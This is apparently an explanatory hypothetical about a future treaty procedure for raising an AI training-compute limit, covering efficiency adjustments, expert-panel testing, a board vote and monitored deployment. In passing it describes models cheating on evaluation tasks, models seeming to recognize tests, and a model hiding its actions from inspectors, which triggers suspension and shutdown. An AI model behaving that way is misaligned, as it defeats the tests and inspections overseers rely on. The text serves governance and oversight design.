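Suppose that in 2032 a treaty limits training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and South Korea asks the board to double the limit for all countries. The treaty allows one increase a year, and no increase may more than double what developers could achieve under the limit when the board last set it.

The secretariat has 15 days to check the request. Its specialists estimate that approved training techniques have become 1.5 times as efficient since the board set the current limit. A run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore achieve what would have taken 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> then. That is a threefold increase, so the secretariat rejects the request without a vote. South Korea applies again for 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a 1.95-fold increase, which is allowed. The rule is fixed, but its result depends on the efficiency estimate, so the secretariat has to publish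 its calculation and South Korea may challenge it before the expert panel.

The panel of nine then has 90 days. It tests six models trained close to the existing limit, using tasks that no developer has seen. The treaty sets a maximum time horizon of ten hours for models at this level. The most capable of the six scores seven hours if cheating counts as failure and twelve if it counts as success. The treaty requires the panel to use the result less favorable to the applicant unless it can remove the cause of the difference. Two independent teams repair the tasks that the model exploited and test it again. They measure time horizons of eight and nine hours.

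The time horizon of existing models does not show how a somewhat stronger one would behave, so the panel also has to estimate the risk from the increase. The states will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and at least seven panel members must estimate that the risk is lower. Exactly seven do, while the other two write that the models seemed to recognize some of the tests, and they recommend waiting for better tests.

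The board has 30 days to vote, and the increase needs ten of its 15 votes. A government may oppose the increase even if it accepts the panel's estimate, for instance because it thinks its labor market needs more time to adjust, but it has to publish that reason. Eleven states vote in favor, three vote against and one abstains, so the limit rises. If only nine had voted in favor, the limit would have stayed at 10<sup>24</sup>, and South Korea could have applied again with new evidence.

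For the first year, developers must keep models trained under the higher limit in monitored data centers and may not publish their weights. If one of these models hides its actions from inspectors, the Director-General can suspend the increase and shut down every copy the same day. If developers published the weights, people could copy them anywhere, and suspending the increase would stop new training runs but not recall the existing models.

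A request to end the ban on superintelligence could not go through the same procedure, because developers cannot approach superintelligence in steps of known size. Experts could still report on the evidence and governments could vote, but they could not count on correcting a mistake afterwards.
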